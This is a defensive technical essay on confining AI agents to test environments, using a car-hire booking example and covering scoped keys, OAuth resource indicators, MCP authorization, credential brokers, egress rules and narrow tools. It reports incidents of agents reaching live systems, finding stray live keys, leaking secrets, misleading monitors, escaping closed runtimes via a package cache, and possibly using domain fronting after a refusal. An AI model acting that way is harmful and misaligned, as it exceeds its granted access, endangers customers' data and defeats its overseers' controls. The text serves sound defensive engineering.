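Hawaii's alert software had a weak switch between test and live alerts. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) presents the FCC staff's preliminary finding that officers sent both kinds from the same interface with the same login, choosing from a drop-down menu that mixed test and live templates. The software then showed the same prompt for both, "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" Other agencies commonly kept live alerts in a separate application or behind a separate choice at login, and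 some software marked the test environment with colours or watermarks.

But the officer had meant to send a live alert. A supervisor had started an unannounced drill by playing a recording that included both "exercise, exercise, exercise" and "this is not a drill", and the officer reported hearing only the second phrase. Wiley cautioned that the staff couldn't judge this account because the officer had refused to speak to them. The final report in April accepted the account, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction through the same alert systems.

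A clearer prompt, such as "You are about to send a LIVE alert", would not have stopped the officer, who intended to send one. McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, told a Senate committee that requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented the alert, because nobody else on duty believed the threat was real. The FCC's final recommendations, reprinted in NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* (2018), included requiring this approval and separating live alerts from test environments.

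Separation would help an agent that picks the wrong template by mistake. An agent with a false belief about its environment is more like the officer, but it usually makes the opposite error and mistakes a live system for a test. In the table above, that agent writes `test_mode=false` or uses the live tool because it thinks nothing there is real, and no default stops it.

The comparison is weaker for the second officer. The officer's colleagues had heard the same recording and understood it correctly, but a reviewing model may have no such independent view. Codex sends its reviewer the planned action and the recent context, so a false description of the database could mislead the reviewer too, much as the model's statements misled Anthropic's monitors. The car-hire firm could reduce this risk by having the server, rather than the agent, supply the database name for each approval request.

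## Credentials that work in only one environment

Suppose the car-hire agent concludes that the live database is only a copy, much as Claude concluded that real systems were simulated in Anthropic's incidents. If its key works in both databases, it could delete a family's booking by mistake. If its key works only in staging, the server will refuse every request the agent makes with `test_mode=false` or through the live tool, because the server checks the key on each call, regardless of the agent's reasoning. The firm doesn't need to estimate how often the model makes mistakes, because the model can't delete a live booking through that API without a live credential.

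A key that works in only one environment protects only the API it is for, and only as long as the agent has no other key. The protection also depends on the key's scope. A key can limit the operation, the resource (which service or type of record) and the environment, but many keys limit only one or two of these.

### Test and live keys on one host

Stripe, which processes card payments for other companies, serves both its test service and its live system from api.stripe.com. The key in each request determines whether Stripe stores the resulting objects as test or live data. According to Stripe's *API keys*, secret keys start with `sk_test_` for the test service and `sk_live_` for the live system, and a request in one mode can't reach objects in the other. This design keeps much of the benefit of a shared interface without a flag that the agent could forget. It also fails closed, because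 Stripe returns an error if the harness leaves out the key.

The prefix also helps with human error. A start-up script can block a test job if its key contains `_live_`, which would catch a live key that somebody pasted into the wrong file. The car-hire firm's key, `k_7f3`, doesn't show which environment it belongs to, so a script couldn't check it this way.

A Stripe secret key can perform any operation on any resource, but only within its own environment. Stripe's *Restricted API keys* describes a narrower kind of key, which the company recommends especially for AI agents. The developer chooses None, Read or Write for each type of resource, and the default is None. A restricted test key therefore limits the environment, the operations and the resources. The last two limits are rough, because Write covers both creating and deleting, and a permission applies to a type of record, such as customers,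 rather than to one customer.

Developers can also tag a restricted Stripe key as belonging to an autonomous agent. A designated reviewer must then approve sensitive actions, which by default include payouts, refunds and changes to account settings. This matters mainly when the agent's work requires a live key. Like other approval requirements, it can tire reviewers.

### OAuth scopes and resource indicators

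Many services use OAuth, a standard in which a program asks an authorization server for an access token and sends that token with its requests. The program also asks for scopes, such as `bookings:write`, which limits the operation and the type of record. *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig) points out that a scope typically describes what access the program wants, not where it will use that access. If the staging and live APIs both accept tokens from the same authorization server, a token with the `bookings:write` scope may allow writing in both.

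RFC 8707 adds a `resource` parameter that identifies the API a token is for. When the car-hire harness requests a token, it sets this parameter to `https://staging-api.example.com/`. The authorization server should then record that address in the token as its audience, the service that may accept it. If the agent sends the token to the live API, the live API rejects it because the audience doesn't match.

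A resource indicator limits a token to one service, but it limits the token to one environment only if each environment has its own address. If one address serves both databases and a flag selects between them, the token works for both. A separate path can be enough to distinguish the environments. Campbell and colleagues recommend including the part of the address that identifies a tenant (one customer on a shared server), and a firm could use a path such as `/staging/` in the same way.

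However, some authorization servers ignore the parameter and issue a token without the limit, according to *Resource Token Response Parameter* (2026), a draft from the IETF, the body that publishes internet standards. RFC 8707 gives the client no standard way to detect this. Before the agent starts, the firm can try a harmless read on the live API with the new token and cancel the run if the read succeeds.

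Suppose the booking API offers 50 operations in each of three environments: development, staging and live. A blanket token permits all 150 combinations of operation and environment. The agent's task needs only two of them, reading and deleting a booking in staging.

| Token | Permitted pairs | Can delete a live booking |
|---|---|---|
| All operations, all environments | 50 × 3 = 150 | Yes |
| Read and delete, all environments | 2 × 3 = 6 | Yes |
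| All operations, staging only | 50 × 1 = 50 | No |
| Read and delete, staging only | 2 × 1 = 2 | No |

Only the token with six pairs can delete the family's booking, even though it looks much safer than the one with 50. If the firm has time to add only one limit, it should restrict the environment. The number of pairs also doesn't show how many individual records a token can reach. Even the two-pair token can delete every booking in staging, not just booking 4471.

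Campbell and colleagues describe an OAuth token's requested rights as "the cartesian product of all the scopes at all the target services", meaning that every scope applies at every service. Suppose the agent has to read a live booking and delete its copy in staging. A single token with both scopes and both services would permit all four combinations, including deletion in the live database. The firm needs two tokens, one for reading live data and one for deleting in staging, and a harness that attaches the right one to each call.

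### Short-lived tokens and separate accounts

An expiry time limits how long a mistake or a theft can continue, but it doesn't limit the operation, the resource or the environment. The example tokens in RFC 8707 last an hour, and an agent that deletes one booking per second could delete 3,600 in that time. Expiry helps more with a token that somebody left in a file last month.

An agent that works for ten hours needs a series of one-hour access tokens, which the harness gets by presenting a longer-lived credential called a refresh token. According to Campbell and colleagues, a refresh token still covers everything in the original grant even when each access token covers only part of it. If the developer once approved access to both staging and live, an agent that finds the refresh token, along with any client credentials the authorization server requires, may be able to request a live token.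 The harness should therefore keep the refresh token outside the isolated runtime.

An agent's access can also change from one step to the next. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends giving the part of an agent that carries out a plan only the tool it needs for the current step. A harness could handle tokens the same way, waiting until the agent reaches a deletion step before requesting a token that permits deletion.

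Firms that rent their servers can put the test environment and the live system in separate accounts with the cloud provider. Each account has its own users, keys and databases, and a key from the test account has no rights in the live one unless somebody grants them. This separation applies to every resource in an account, including backups and servers that the booking API's own keys don't cover. It doesn't restrict what a key can do within its own account, so an administrator's key for the test account can still delete everything there.

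Separate accounts keep an agent out of live systems only if nothing connects them. An agent can cross from one account to another through a deployment tool that can log in to both, or through a backup store they share. Stripe's organization key also connects accounts, because it works across several Stripe accounts. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends separation on a smaller scale, with a dedicated OpenAI project for each application or workload.

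### Authorization in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (2026), or MCP, is a standard way for an agent's software to connect to servers that offer tools. The car-hire firm might run an MCP server for its booking database. The current specification, dated 28 July 2026, builds on OAuth and uses scopes and resource indicators.

If a client connects without a valid token, the server can refuse and return the scope the client needs, such as `files:read`, which the client should then request. If the server doesn't return a scope, the client should request all the scopes on the server's published list. The agent can therefore get a broader token if the server's operator doesn't specify a scope. The operator can reduce this risk by keeping the list short, since it doesn't have to include every scope the server uses.

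The Model Context Protocol specification states that a token can be tied to one service only if the authorization server supports it. Clients must also send the `resource` parameter, and servers must validate the tokens they receive. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees the protocol, the July revision also reinforces the rule that a client shouldn't reuse its own identifying credentials with a different authorization server. That rule helps if the staging and live systems have separate authorization servers.

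Together, these rules limit which operations a token allows and which service accepts it. They limit the token to one environment only if staging has its own MCP server, or at least its own address. The rules also cover only the connection between the client and the MCP server, which probably logs in to the booking database with its own credential. If that credential works in both the staging and live databases, a request made with a narrow token can still delete live data. This is the confused deputy problem Hardy described, with the MCP server in the compiler's role.

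Many Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers run on the developer's own machine and don't use OAuth. The MCP specification before the July revision made authorization optional and had local servers take credentials from the environment, which usually means environment variables. An agent with a shell on the same machine can often read those variables.

### How a credential broker works

Code that an agent writes can read any key stored in its isolated runtime. A credential broker lets the agent use a key without having it there. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a broker for Docker Sandboxes, the company's isolated runtimes for agents. It works as follows:

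1. The developer stores the real key outside the runtime, normally in the keychain of their own computer's operating system.
2. The runtime receives a placeholder such as `proxy-managed`.
3. The agent's code sends an HTTPS request with the placeholder where the key belongs.
4. A proxy outside the runtime intercepts the request and checks whether its destination is an approved host for that key.
5. If the host matches, the proxy inserts the real key and forwards the request. Otherwise it doesn't add the key.

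If the agent prints the placeholder in a log or sends it to a stranger's server, nobody can use it. However, some services return the real key in their response, for example in an error message that repeats the request headers. For some types of secret, Docker's proxy looks for the key and masks it, but Docker warns that the proxy can miss some cases, such as a key that a service splits across two fields. Add-ons from outside Docker need the developer's approval before they can use a key. If nobody is there to approve, the runtime starts without the key.

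OpenAI also lets the agent see one key, but that key can do very little. OpenAI's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes a setup in which OpenAI runs the harness and the customer runs a program called the executor on the agent's machine. The executor needs a key to connect, and the agent's code can read it. The customer sets all of the key's permissions to None except the one for connecting an environment, which here means the agent's machine, and keeps the application's broader key elsewhere. For keys to other companies' services, OpenAI recommends a broker. It adds that copying a key from a secrets manager into the agent's runtime still exposes it to the agent's code.

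A proxy that adds the key to requests hides it from the agent but still lets the agent do everything the key allows. Suppose the car-hire firm puts `k_7f3`, which works in both databases, behind a proxy and approves requests to api.example.com. The agent sends a request to delete live booking 4471, with a placeholder where the key should be. Because the host is approved, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the key, and the server deletes the booking.

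Docker's documentation includes two examples of agents using broad credentials through a broker. In one, a command gives the proxy the token from the developer's own GitHub login, so the agent can do whatever that token permits in every repository it covers. The other uses SSH keys, which developers use to log in to servers and send code. The private keys stay outside the runtime, where the agent can't copy them, but programs inside it can request signatures, so the agent can still log in with the keys wherever the network rules allow.

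Approving hosts doesn't separate test from live when both use the same host, as Stripe's do. The key the broker holds then determines which one the agent reaches. Docker makes a stored service key available to every runtime unless the developer limits it to one. A key for a single runtime takes precedence over a global key for the same service, but if somebody removes it, Docker goes back to the global one. If a developer had stored a live booking key globally and a staging key for the test runtime, deleting the staging key would send the agent's next request to the live system, even though the agent's code hadn't changed. Keeping live keys out of the global store prevents this.

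### Keys that the agent finds

The main objection to all these measures is that an agent with a staging key may also find a live one, as the PocketOS agent did with a token for the hosting company Railway. A key that works only in staging does not protect live systems if the agent can also read a settings file containing a live key.

Udinmwen (2026) reports in *'I leaked secrets'*, a TechRadar article of 22 November, that a coding assistant exposed live passwords during a routine code review. It couldn't find its configuration file, so it read all the computer's environment variables. According to the headline, the assistant admitted leaking production passwords and HR tokens after repeatedly reading entire configuration files across 10 sessions.

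The report relies entirely on NordLayer, a security company with a commercial interest in the problem, and one vendor's account can't show how often this happens. The assistant's confession adds little, because a model can give a plausible but inaccurate explanation of its behaviour. "Leaked" is also vague. A password that appears in an agent's session may reach the model's provider and the session log, which is reason enough to replace it, but that doesn't mean a stranger obtained it or that the agent used it on a live system. The basic mechanism is still easy to believe, because a single shell command prints every environment variable, and an agent that is missing one setting has an obvious reason to run it.

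Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), from the Korean and Singaporean AI safety institutes, tested whether agents leak data when there is no attacker. The 12 realistic tasks included customer support and DevOps, the work of running software systems. The researchers argue that an agent can expose sensitive information even when a user makes a harmless request.

There is better evidence that live keys accumulate in agents' own files. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports that when a developer approves a command with "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves the exact command in a settings file, including any password in it. The security company Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of this file on GitHub. Across 1,994 repositories, they contained 2,539 secrets, including a production database password and the owner password for a medical-records database.

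An earlier scan, described in TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026), covered about 46,500 software packages. It found 428 copies of the settings file, of which 33, or one in 13, contained live credentials. Apiiro found secrets in roughly one repository in 52, but the two firms looked in different places and may have recognised secrets differently. Apiiro also sells security products, but its figures are easier to check than NordLayer's story because other people can look for the same public files. Both scans show that approving a command can put a live credential in the project folder, where the next agent will probably look, though neither shows that an agent misused one.

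Before the agent's first run, a firm can list every credential that the agent's account can read. Automatic scanners help only partly, because they look for recognisable key formats and, according to Apiiro, mostly miss a password typed after `PGPASSWORD=` in an ordinary command. Somebody also has to check the likely places, such as environment variables, settings files, chat transcripts and the agent's memory files.

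Old keys are harmless once they expire, but the firm has to choose the right time for that. When a developer replaces a Stripe key, the old one can keep working for up to seven days so that the firm's programs can switch over without interruption. This delay suits a planned change, but if an agent has just printed the key in a log, the firm should make the old key expire immediately.

The most reliable measure is to keep live keys off test machines so that an agent can't find them there. This is easy in a fresh runtime but much harder on a developer's laptop, because the developer may need live access for other work. Moving the agent into an isolated runtime helps, provided the project folder copied into it doesn't contain a live key.

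Stripe's access policies also let a firm restrict a live key to the network addresses of its production servers. If an agent finds the key on a test machine with a different address and tries to use it, Stripe blocks the request and notifies the firm. The policy doesn't help if the test machine and the production servers reach the internet through the same address.

### The cost of many narrow keys

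Stripe's guide to replacing an unrestricted key shows the work involved. A developer reviews the code and request logs, works out which permissions each call needs and creates a restricted test key. They then run the tests, look for refused requests and add the missing permissions before creating a matching live key and retiring the old one. Stripe recommends a separate key for each service, environment or outside integration. A firm with four services and three environments would have 12 keys instead of one, and replacing each every three months would mean 48 replacements a year. Someone could paste the wrong key during any of these, although scheduled rotation and a secrets manager can automate much of the work.

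Permissions are harder to choose for an agent, because the logs show only what its earlier jobs needed and its next job may need something else. Stripe's error message states which permission is missing, so a developer can add it quickly. But a developer under time pressure may instead grant Write access to a whole category and never remove it. A refused request may also lead the agent to search for another key, which is one more reason to do the inventory first.

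Separating environments takes much less work than tailoring permissions to each task. The car-hire firm needs one extra key for its booking API, and the agent can use that same key to delete test bookings or change prices in staging. If its server can already tell the two keys apart, a small firm could set this up in an afternoon and restrict the key's operations later. For live work, those restrictions have to come first. An agent that has to remove a duplicate live booking needs a live key, and limiting that key to the live environment doesn't protect other customers' bookings. Their protection depends on which operations and records the key covers, and on whether somebody has to approve the deletion.

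## Separate hosts and closed networks

A staging-only key no longer protects customers once the agent finds a live key. If the test service has its own host name, a network rule can still block requests to the live service, because the rule filters only by destination.

### Test services with their own address

PayPal, the payments company, runs its test service at api-m.sandbox.paypal.com and its live API at api-m.paypal.com, according to PayPal's *REST API URLs*. Developers create fictitious accounts for the test service, and payments between them are mock transactions that involve no live account. Plaid, which connects apps to their users' bank accounts, runs its test service at sandbox.plaid.com, with test banks and test customers. Plaid's *Sandbox overview* also describes an MCP server that lets an agent work with this test service. Finix, another payments company, runs its test and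 live environments on different registered domains, and Finix's *Environments* states that the two share no credentials.

A separate test host can run the same code as the live one. PackageX, a logistics software company, runs identical code in both environments and separates only the databases and domains. PackageX's *Getting Started* explains that customers then don't have to worry about accidentally switching test mode off. This weakens the main argument for a shared interface, because tests still run the code that customers use, as long as somebody installs every update on both hosts.

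Other providers, such as Stripe, use one host for both test and live environments. Stripe also lets a coding agent create an anonymous test environment with working keys and no account, according to Stripe's *Sandboxes*, so a developer has less reason to give the agent a company key. For its payment links, the cryptocurrency company Coinbase uses the same host and keys in both environments and separates them only by adding `/sandbox` to the path for tests. Coinbase's sample code chooses the live path if the variable `NODE_ENV` is set to `production` and the test path otherwise, so a missing variable is harmless. But many programs also use that value to turn on performance settings, so a firm may well set it on a staging server, which would then create links for real payments.

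HTTPS encrypts a request's path and API key, but the host name usually travels unencrypted at the start of the connection. A firewall can therefore distinguish PayPal's two environments by their host names, without decrypting the request. Stripe and Coinbase each use the same host name for both environments, so a firewall would have to decrypt the traffic to tell which one a request is for.

### From an address to an enforced boundary

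A separate host by itself is only a stated boundary, because an agent can change the address it calls. PayPal tells developers to go live by changing the base URL, which means deleting `sandbox.` from it. The car-hire agent could just as easily change staging-api.example.com to api.example.com, by mistake or because staging was down.

A separate test host becomes an enforced boundary when the agent's machine blocks all outgoing traffic except to that host, and the agent can't change the rule. Blocking only the live host, api.example.com, would be weaker because the agent could still connect to the live database directly or through an unlisted server. Anthropic now wants cybersecurity evaluations to permit only one outside connection, to the model's own API, and it has set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default.

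Suppose the agent's code, in an isolated runtime, tries to send the deletion to api.example.com. It must first look up that name's numeric address. Vercel, a cloud company that rents out such runtimes, blocks even these lookups in its `deny-all` mode, according to *Sandbox firewall*. A program can otherwise smuggle data out in the names it looks up. An agent with enough permissions could also edit its machine's list of names so that staging-api.example.com points to the live server. Sail, another runtime provider, prevents this by looking up each allowed name itself and ignoring the address the agent's machine chose.

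The firewall then compares the name with its allowlist, where a loose pattern can let the agent reach the live system. On Vercel, `*.example.com` covers both of the car-hire firm's hosts. The firewall for GitHub's Copilot cloud agent allows every subdomain of a listed domain, so in GitHub's example an entry for packages.contoso.corp also allows prod.packages.contoso.corp. The car-hire firm should list staging-api.example.com in full. It should also avoid allowing a range of numeric addresses, because on Vercel that lets the agent reach any server in the range, regardless of the rules about names.

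A proxy outside the runtime often makes this check. Docker's *Local policy* describes one that handles every outbound TCP connection, the type used by web requests and most database connections. A proxy that doesn't decrypt the traffic has to rely on the name announced at the start of the connection. The encrypted request inside can name a different host, which is called domain fronting. This works if the receiving server accepts the mismatch. If one server receives traffic for both of the firm's APIs and sorts it by the inner name, an agent could announce the staging host and request the live one. An agent is unlikely to do this by accident, but a capable one might try it after a refusal. Vercel can decrypt the request and overwrite the inner name. The firm could also give each API its own receiving server.

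Products handle blocked connections differently. Sail lets the connection open and then closes it, which an agent could mistake for a faulty server. GitHub adds a warning to the agent's proposed code change so a person can see the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. Docker's stricter presets block a request that no rule covers and ask the developer whether to allow it. Claude Code may retry a blocked command outside its sandbox if the user approves, though an administrator can turn this off, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. The Docker and Claude Code prompts are convenient, but they make the network restriction depend on a person's approval again.

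The defaults also vary:

- Vercel's runtimes start with unrestricted internet access. An empty allowlist blocks everything, but if the developer sets no policy at all, the network stays open.
- Codex's cloud version turns the agent's internet access off, but OpenAI's *Agent internet access* notes that setup scripts run with full access before the agent starts.
- In Docker's account-level policies, new accounts block every destination, while Docker left older accounts open. Rules written for a developer's own machine don't carry over to Docker's cloud runtimes, as Docker's *Manage cloud network policy* warns.
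- Claude Code's sandbox allows no domains at first. If the sandbox can't start, for example because a package is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs the commands without it, unless someone has set `failIfUnavailable`.

Because of these differences, the car-hire firm should test the rule from inside the runtime before each run. A harmless request to api.example.com should fail, and the same request to the staging host should succeed.

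### Four combinations of key and host

The car-hire firm now has a test key and a live key, and each host accepts only its own key. The table shows what happens when the agent sends its request to delete booking 4471.

| Key and host | Open network | Egress rule allows only the test host |
|---|---|---|
| Test key, test host | Deletes the staging record | Deletes the staging record |
| Test key, live host | The live server refuses the key | The firewall blocks the request |
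| Live key, test host | The test server refuses the key, but may have logged it | The test server refuses the key, but may have logged it |
| Live key, live host | Deletes the family's booking | The firewall blocks the request |

*Sandbox vs Production Environments*, by the payments company Monnify, lists sending a test key to the live host as one of the most common errors. The live server refuses the request, so customers are safe, but the error shows how easily a key can be sent to the wrong address.

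The table does not apply if both hosts accept the same key. When Plaid introduced separate keys for each environment in 2018, it copied each customer's existing key to all three to ease the transition (*Introducing API secrets by environment*, 2018). Until a customer replaced those copies, a request sent to the wrong address could reach live data.

With separate keys and the egress rule, a mistaken deletion in the live database requires three errors: a live key, the live host and a missing or faulty rule. If each occurred independently in one run out of 100, all three would coincide in one run out of a million. They are not independent if one settings file holds the key, the host and the allowlist, because a developer who loads the live version of that file makes all three errors at once. If c is the chance of loading the wrong file and p is the chance of each separate error, the chance of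 all three is

c + (1 − c)p³

With c = 0.1% and p = 1%, the result is about 0.1%, roughly 1,000 times the figure for independent errors. Adding a fourth setting to the same file would barely change the result.

An agent that finds a live key will often find the live host's address too, since the same file often contains both. The egress rule therefore provides most of the added protection, and the firm should keep it where neither the agent nor the application's settings can change it. Claude Code, for instance, stops sandboxed commands from editing its settings files. The firm could also have whoever runs its network maintain the rule.

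### Names and addresses for fictional targets

A test may need a fictional company, but an invented name can turn out to be someone's, as happened in one of the evaluations in which Claude broke into real systems. RFC 2606, an internet standards document from 1999, reserves the endings `.test`, `.example` and `.invalid` for such uses, so nobody can register a public domain under them. Under RFC 6761, from 2013, name servers should by default answer that a `.test` name doesn't exist instead of passing the query on, and a lookup of an `.invalid` name should always fail.

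A fictional company that the agent has to contact should have a `.test` domain name. The test environment's own name server resolves it to an address, and if somebody leaves the network open, the name still won't lead to a real company. An `.invalid` name suits addresses that should never work, such as a made-up customer's email, and `.example` is for documentation. RFC 2606 also reserves example.com, but a real web server runs there, so it is a poor choice for a target that an agent will attack.

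RFC 5737 reserves three blocks of 256 numeric addresses for documentation, which begin with 192.0.2, 198.51.100 and 203.0.113. Public networks shouldn't carry traffic to these addresses, so using one in a prompt or a test record shouldn't lead an agent to a stranger's server. The blocks aren't meant for working machines, even local ones, so a target that has to respond needs a private address.

Reserved names have some drawbacks. Public certificate authorities, which vouch for websites' identities, don't issue certificates for `.test` names, so the firm has to create its own and configure the runtime to trust them. A model can also tell from the name that it is in a test, which some evaluators would want to hide.

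### Leaks between separate environments

Two environments with separate hosts and databases can still share another backend system. Suppose the car-hire firm's staging and live APIs keep scanned driving licences in one file store. When the agent deletes booking 4471 in staging, the API also deletes the family's licence scan, which is filed under the same number. The egress rule on the agent's machine can't prevent this, because the staging server sends the request to the file store. The firm has to apply the same separation to every server behind the test host.

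Stripe's older test mode shares some settings with live mode, and Stripe's *Testing use cases* warns that changing them in the test dashboard might also affect live mode. Stripe's newer test environments isolate their settings completely. A shared login system causes a similar problem. If the car-hire firm keeps one staff directory for both environments, an agent that removes old users in staging could lock a colleague out of the live system.

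A test service can also reach a live system through webhooks, the requests that many services send to a customer's registered address to report events. Plaid's test service sends nearly all the webhooks that the live one would, and an agent can trigger many of them on demand. If a developer copied the live configuration, the registered address may be the live booking site, which then receives events about a bank account that doesn't exist. Coinbase recommends separate webhook addresses for test and live events, and it sends test events only to subscriptions labelled `sandbox`.

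Data copied from a live system gives the agent another route out of staging. The car-hire firm filled staging from the live database, so most test records contain real email addresses. If the staging server can send mail, the agent could delete a test booking and send a real customer a cancellation notice. Plaid's test service sends no emails or text messages, and Stripe's doesn't email customers by default. A copied database may also contain live keys and callback addresses, which the firm should replace before the agent starts.

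A chain of providers makes it harder to tell what is live. Rutter, a company whose API connects to other financial services, has a test mode separate from Plaid's. According to Rutter's *Plaid guide*, to use Plaid's test service through Rutter, a developer has to use Rutter's production mode and switch on a "Sandbox Mode" setting for Plaid. If the developer leaves that setting off, the connection goes to real banks, so the design fails open.

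A permitted service may connect to places the agent can't reach directly. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026, OpenAI's models got onto the internet by exploiting a package cache that served their closed runtimes. An agent can also reach a live system through a permitted service's ordinary features. Codex's preset allowlist includes github.com, and at many firms, pushing new code there starts an automatic release to the live system. OpenAI lets developers restrict the agent to request types meant for reading, which blocks the push but would also block the car-hire agent's deletion in staging.

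Some tools run outside the agent's network. Copilot's firewall doesn't cover MCP servers, and Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. In OpenAI's self-hosted setup, remote MCP tools connect from OpenAI's service, so the customer's egress rule doesn't affect them.

*Networking*, a page in the documentation of the software company Union, advises against relying on an allowlist for untrusted code. It recommends blocking the network completely and copying the data the code needs into the runtime beforehand. The car-hire firm could do this by giving the agent a copy of the staging database as a file. The agent could then delete any record in the copy, but it couldn't test how the booking API responds.

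### How realistic a test service is

Test services often differ from live ones, so an agent that does well in testing may still fail on the live system. Plaid's long list of differences notes that in its test service, a simulated transfer doesn't change the account balance or appear among the transactions, and some products return random results. An agent that checked its work by reading the balance would conclude that a successful transfer had failed. BILL, which makes payment software for businesses, doesn't guarantee that its test service will be available and updates it at least twice a day, according to BILL's *Sandbox vs Production*. PayPal claims that processes behave the same in its test and live environments, though it lists exceptions such as closing an account.

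Test services also fall out of date as the live service changes. Stripe's newer test environments can copy the live settings when a developer creates them, but they don't receive later changes because they are isolated to keep test changes out of live mode.

An unreliable test service is also a safety problem, because the agent may look for another way to finish its task. Anthropic observes that agents often do this when a target is offline, and it asks evaluators to confirm beforehand that each challenge is solvable. The car-hire firm could similarly check that staging is up and contains booking 4471.

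Plaid recommends final tests with real bank data. New customers in the US and Canada can do this on a free trial, which Plaid limits to 10 bank connections. The trial runs in Plaid's production environment, so a firm using it would have to give its agent a live key and add the live host to the allowlist. That may be acceptable for a developer who watches each step, but an agent working alone would no longer be confined to the test environment.

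The firm can make its tests more realistic without giving the agent write access to live data. For its own bookings, it could use a database branch, a writable copy that shares storage with the original and saves only the changes. A branch usually takes little time or space to create, and it contains the unusual records that made-up data lacks. It also contains customers' real details, and masking names and emails protects them but may remove some of the unusual details that made the copy useful. A key that can create and delete branches may also be able to delete the original, so the key should stay out of the agent's runtime.

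A short-lived copy of the whole system, including its files and background programs, can reveal faults that a database branch misses. For instance, if the booking API doesn't mark a test cancellation as a test when sending it to the refund program, the mistake shows up when both programs run together. Such a copy takes more time and storage than a branch, and somebody has to replace the live keys and callback addresses in each new copy. Deleting the copy after each job limits drift and shortens the time that customer data exists in a second place.

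Recorded responses are more useful for other companies' services. A proxy records real requests and their answers once, then replays the answers later without a network connection. But a simple recording only covers requests that were already recorded, and agents often make unexpected ones. It also doesn't keep track of changes, so a deleted booking would still appear in the next reply. The recordings may contain keys or customer data that the firm has to remove.

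A simulated service can generate new answers, and its developers can build it to remember earlier requests. WireMock, which sells such simulations, offers one of PayPal's API with 118 operations. WireMock's *PayPal REST mock API and live sandbox* states that an AI agent tried these operations on the real API and that the recorded traffic was used to check the form of each request and response. A response can have the right form and still be wrong, for example if the simulation accepts a second refund that PayPal would reject. Someone also has to update the simulation whenever PayPal changes its API.

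If the agent only needs to read current live data, it can use a read-only replica, a second database server that continuously copies the live one and rejects changes. In PostgreSQL, the agent can't remove this restriction with a command in its own session, although it can override the read-only default that way. The replica still exposes every customer record that the agent's account may read, and the agent can't test a deletion on it.

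The car-hire firm could combine two of these methods to remove duplicate bookings from its live database. The agent would look for duplicates on a replica and try the deletions on a branch. A member of staff would then review the list of deletions, check that no booking on it had changed in the meantime, and apply it to the live database.

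## Tools that leave dangerous operations out

An egress rule can keep an agent away from a host, but it doesn't limit what the agent does on the hosts the rule allows. Some jobs, such as removing a duplicate live booking, need the live host. The damage a mistake can do there depends on which operations the agent's tools offer. If no tool deletes live bookings, an agent that misreads its task or environment can't delete one through its tools.

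### Three ways to delete a booking

The car-hire firm could give its agent any of three tools for deleting a booking in staging. A shell runs whatever command the model writes. A raw database connection runs any SQL statement the model writes. The function `delete_test_booking(id)` sends one identifier to a server that accepts only test identifiers and connects only to staging.

| The agent's mistake | Shell | Raw database connection | `delete_test_booking(id)` |
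|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the live database for staging | Deletes the family's booking if it can reach the live host and find a key | Deletes the family's booking if the connection leads to the live database | Can't reach the live database |
| Leaves out the record number | May delete every booking | `DELETE FROM bookings` empties the table | The server rejects the call |
| Picks the wrong test record | Deletes the wrong test record | Deletes the wrong test record | Deletes the wrong test record |
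| Cleans up more than the task requires | Can delete files, backups and servers within its reach | Can drop any table that its account owns | Deletes one test booking per call |

The narrow function doesn't make the agent any more accurate, as the third row shows. An agent could also empty staging by calling the function once for each record, so the server needs to limit the number of calls.

Christodorescu and colleagues argue that fixed checks work best at an interface that exposes what an action means, such as the permissions an Android app needs to use protected services. A call to `delete_test_booking` contains the operation and the record, so the server can check both. Shell commands are harder to filter, because the agent can delete the same booking with a web request, a Python script or a program it saved earlier.

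### Identifiers and arguments

The number 4471 exists in both the live and staging databases, so it doesn't show which record the agent means. When the firm copies live records into staging, it could give each copy a new identifier, such as `test_bk_7Q2M9X`. The copying script would have to change the number everywhere it appears, including in deposits and invoices. If the agent then takes a live identifier from an old support ticket and passes it to the deletion tool, the server refuses the request.

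Checking the prefix isn't enough if one server handles both databases. An agent that receives the error "not a test identifier" may put `test_` in front of the live number and try again. The server should look up the record and check the environment stored with it. The random characters also help, because the agent can't work out a valid test identifier from a live one. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, gives similar advice about the identifiers that tools return for things like shopping baskets. It warns that visible structure encourages guessing. It also says that the server should check the caller's rights on every call, because an identifier is only a name.

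A tool that has to work in both environments can require an `environment` argument with no default, so that omitting it causes an error instead of a deletion. The model can still write `live`, but the firm can block that value on the network. If the tool's schema marks the argument with `x-mcp-header`, a client that connects over HTTP copies its value into a request header. A proxy that can read the headers could then reject any request from the agent's machine for the live environment. The server has to check that the header matches the argument, because an agent with a shell could write a request in which they differ.

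Reading and writing belong in separate tools. If a single `manage_booking(action, id)` handles both, the firm can't let the agent look up bookings without also offering it deletion. Splitting it into `find_booking` and `delete_test_booking` lets the firm leave out the deletion tool, or have the lookup tool use a read-only database account. An MCP server may also return a different list of tools depending on the credential in the request, so a token with only a reading scope could produce a list without any deletion tool. The server still has to refuse a deletion call made with that token.

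### Plans, delays and locks

A deletion can take two calls, one that plans the change and one that applies it:

```
plan_deletion(id="test_bk_7Q2M9X")
  environment:   staging
  customer:      Jo Sample, collection 14 March
  also deletes:  1 deposit record
  plan token:    pl_c81e (expires in 10 minutes)

apply_deletion(token="pl_c81e")
```

The server stores the environment, the record and its current version with the token. The second call has no argument for the record, so the agent can't switch to another one after planning. If somebody edits the record before that call, the server rejects it and the agent has to plan again. An `apply_deletion` call without its token does nothing, whereas a dry-run request without its flag would carry out the deletion.

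An agent can make a bad plan and apply it a second later. The plan helps mostly because it gives a person or a program one exact change to approve. Tool names and descriptions should also make clear which call makes the change, since an agent in one evaluation submitted a form while expecting another confirmation page.

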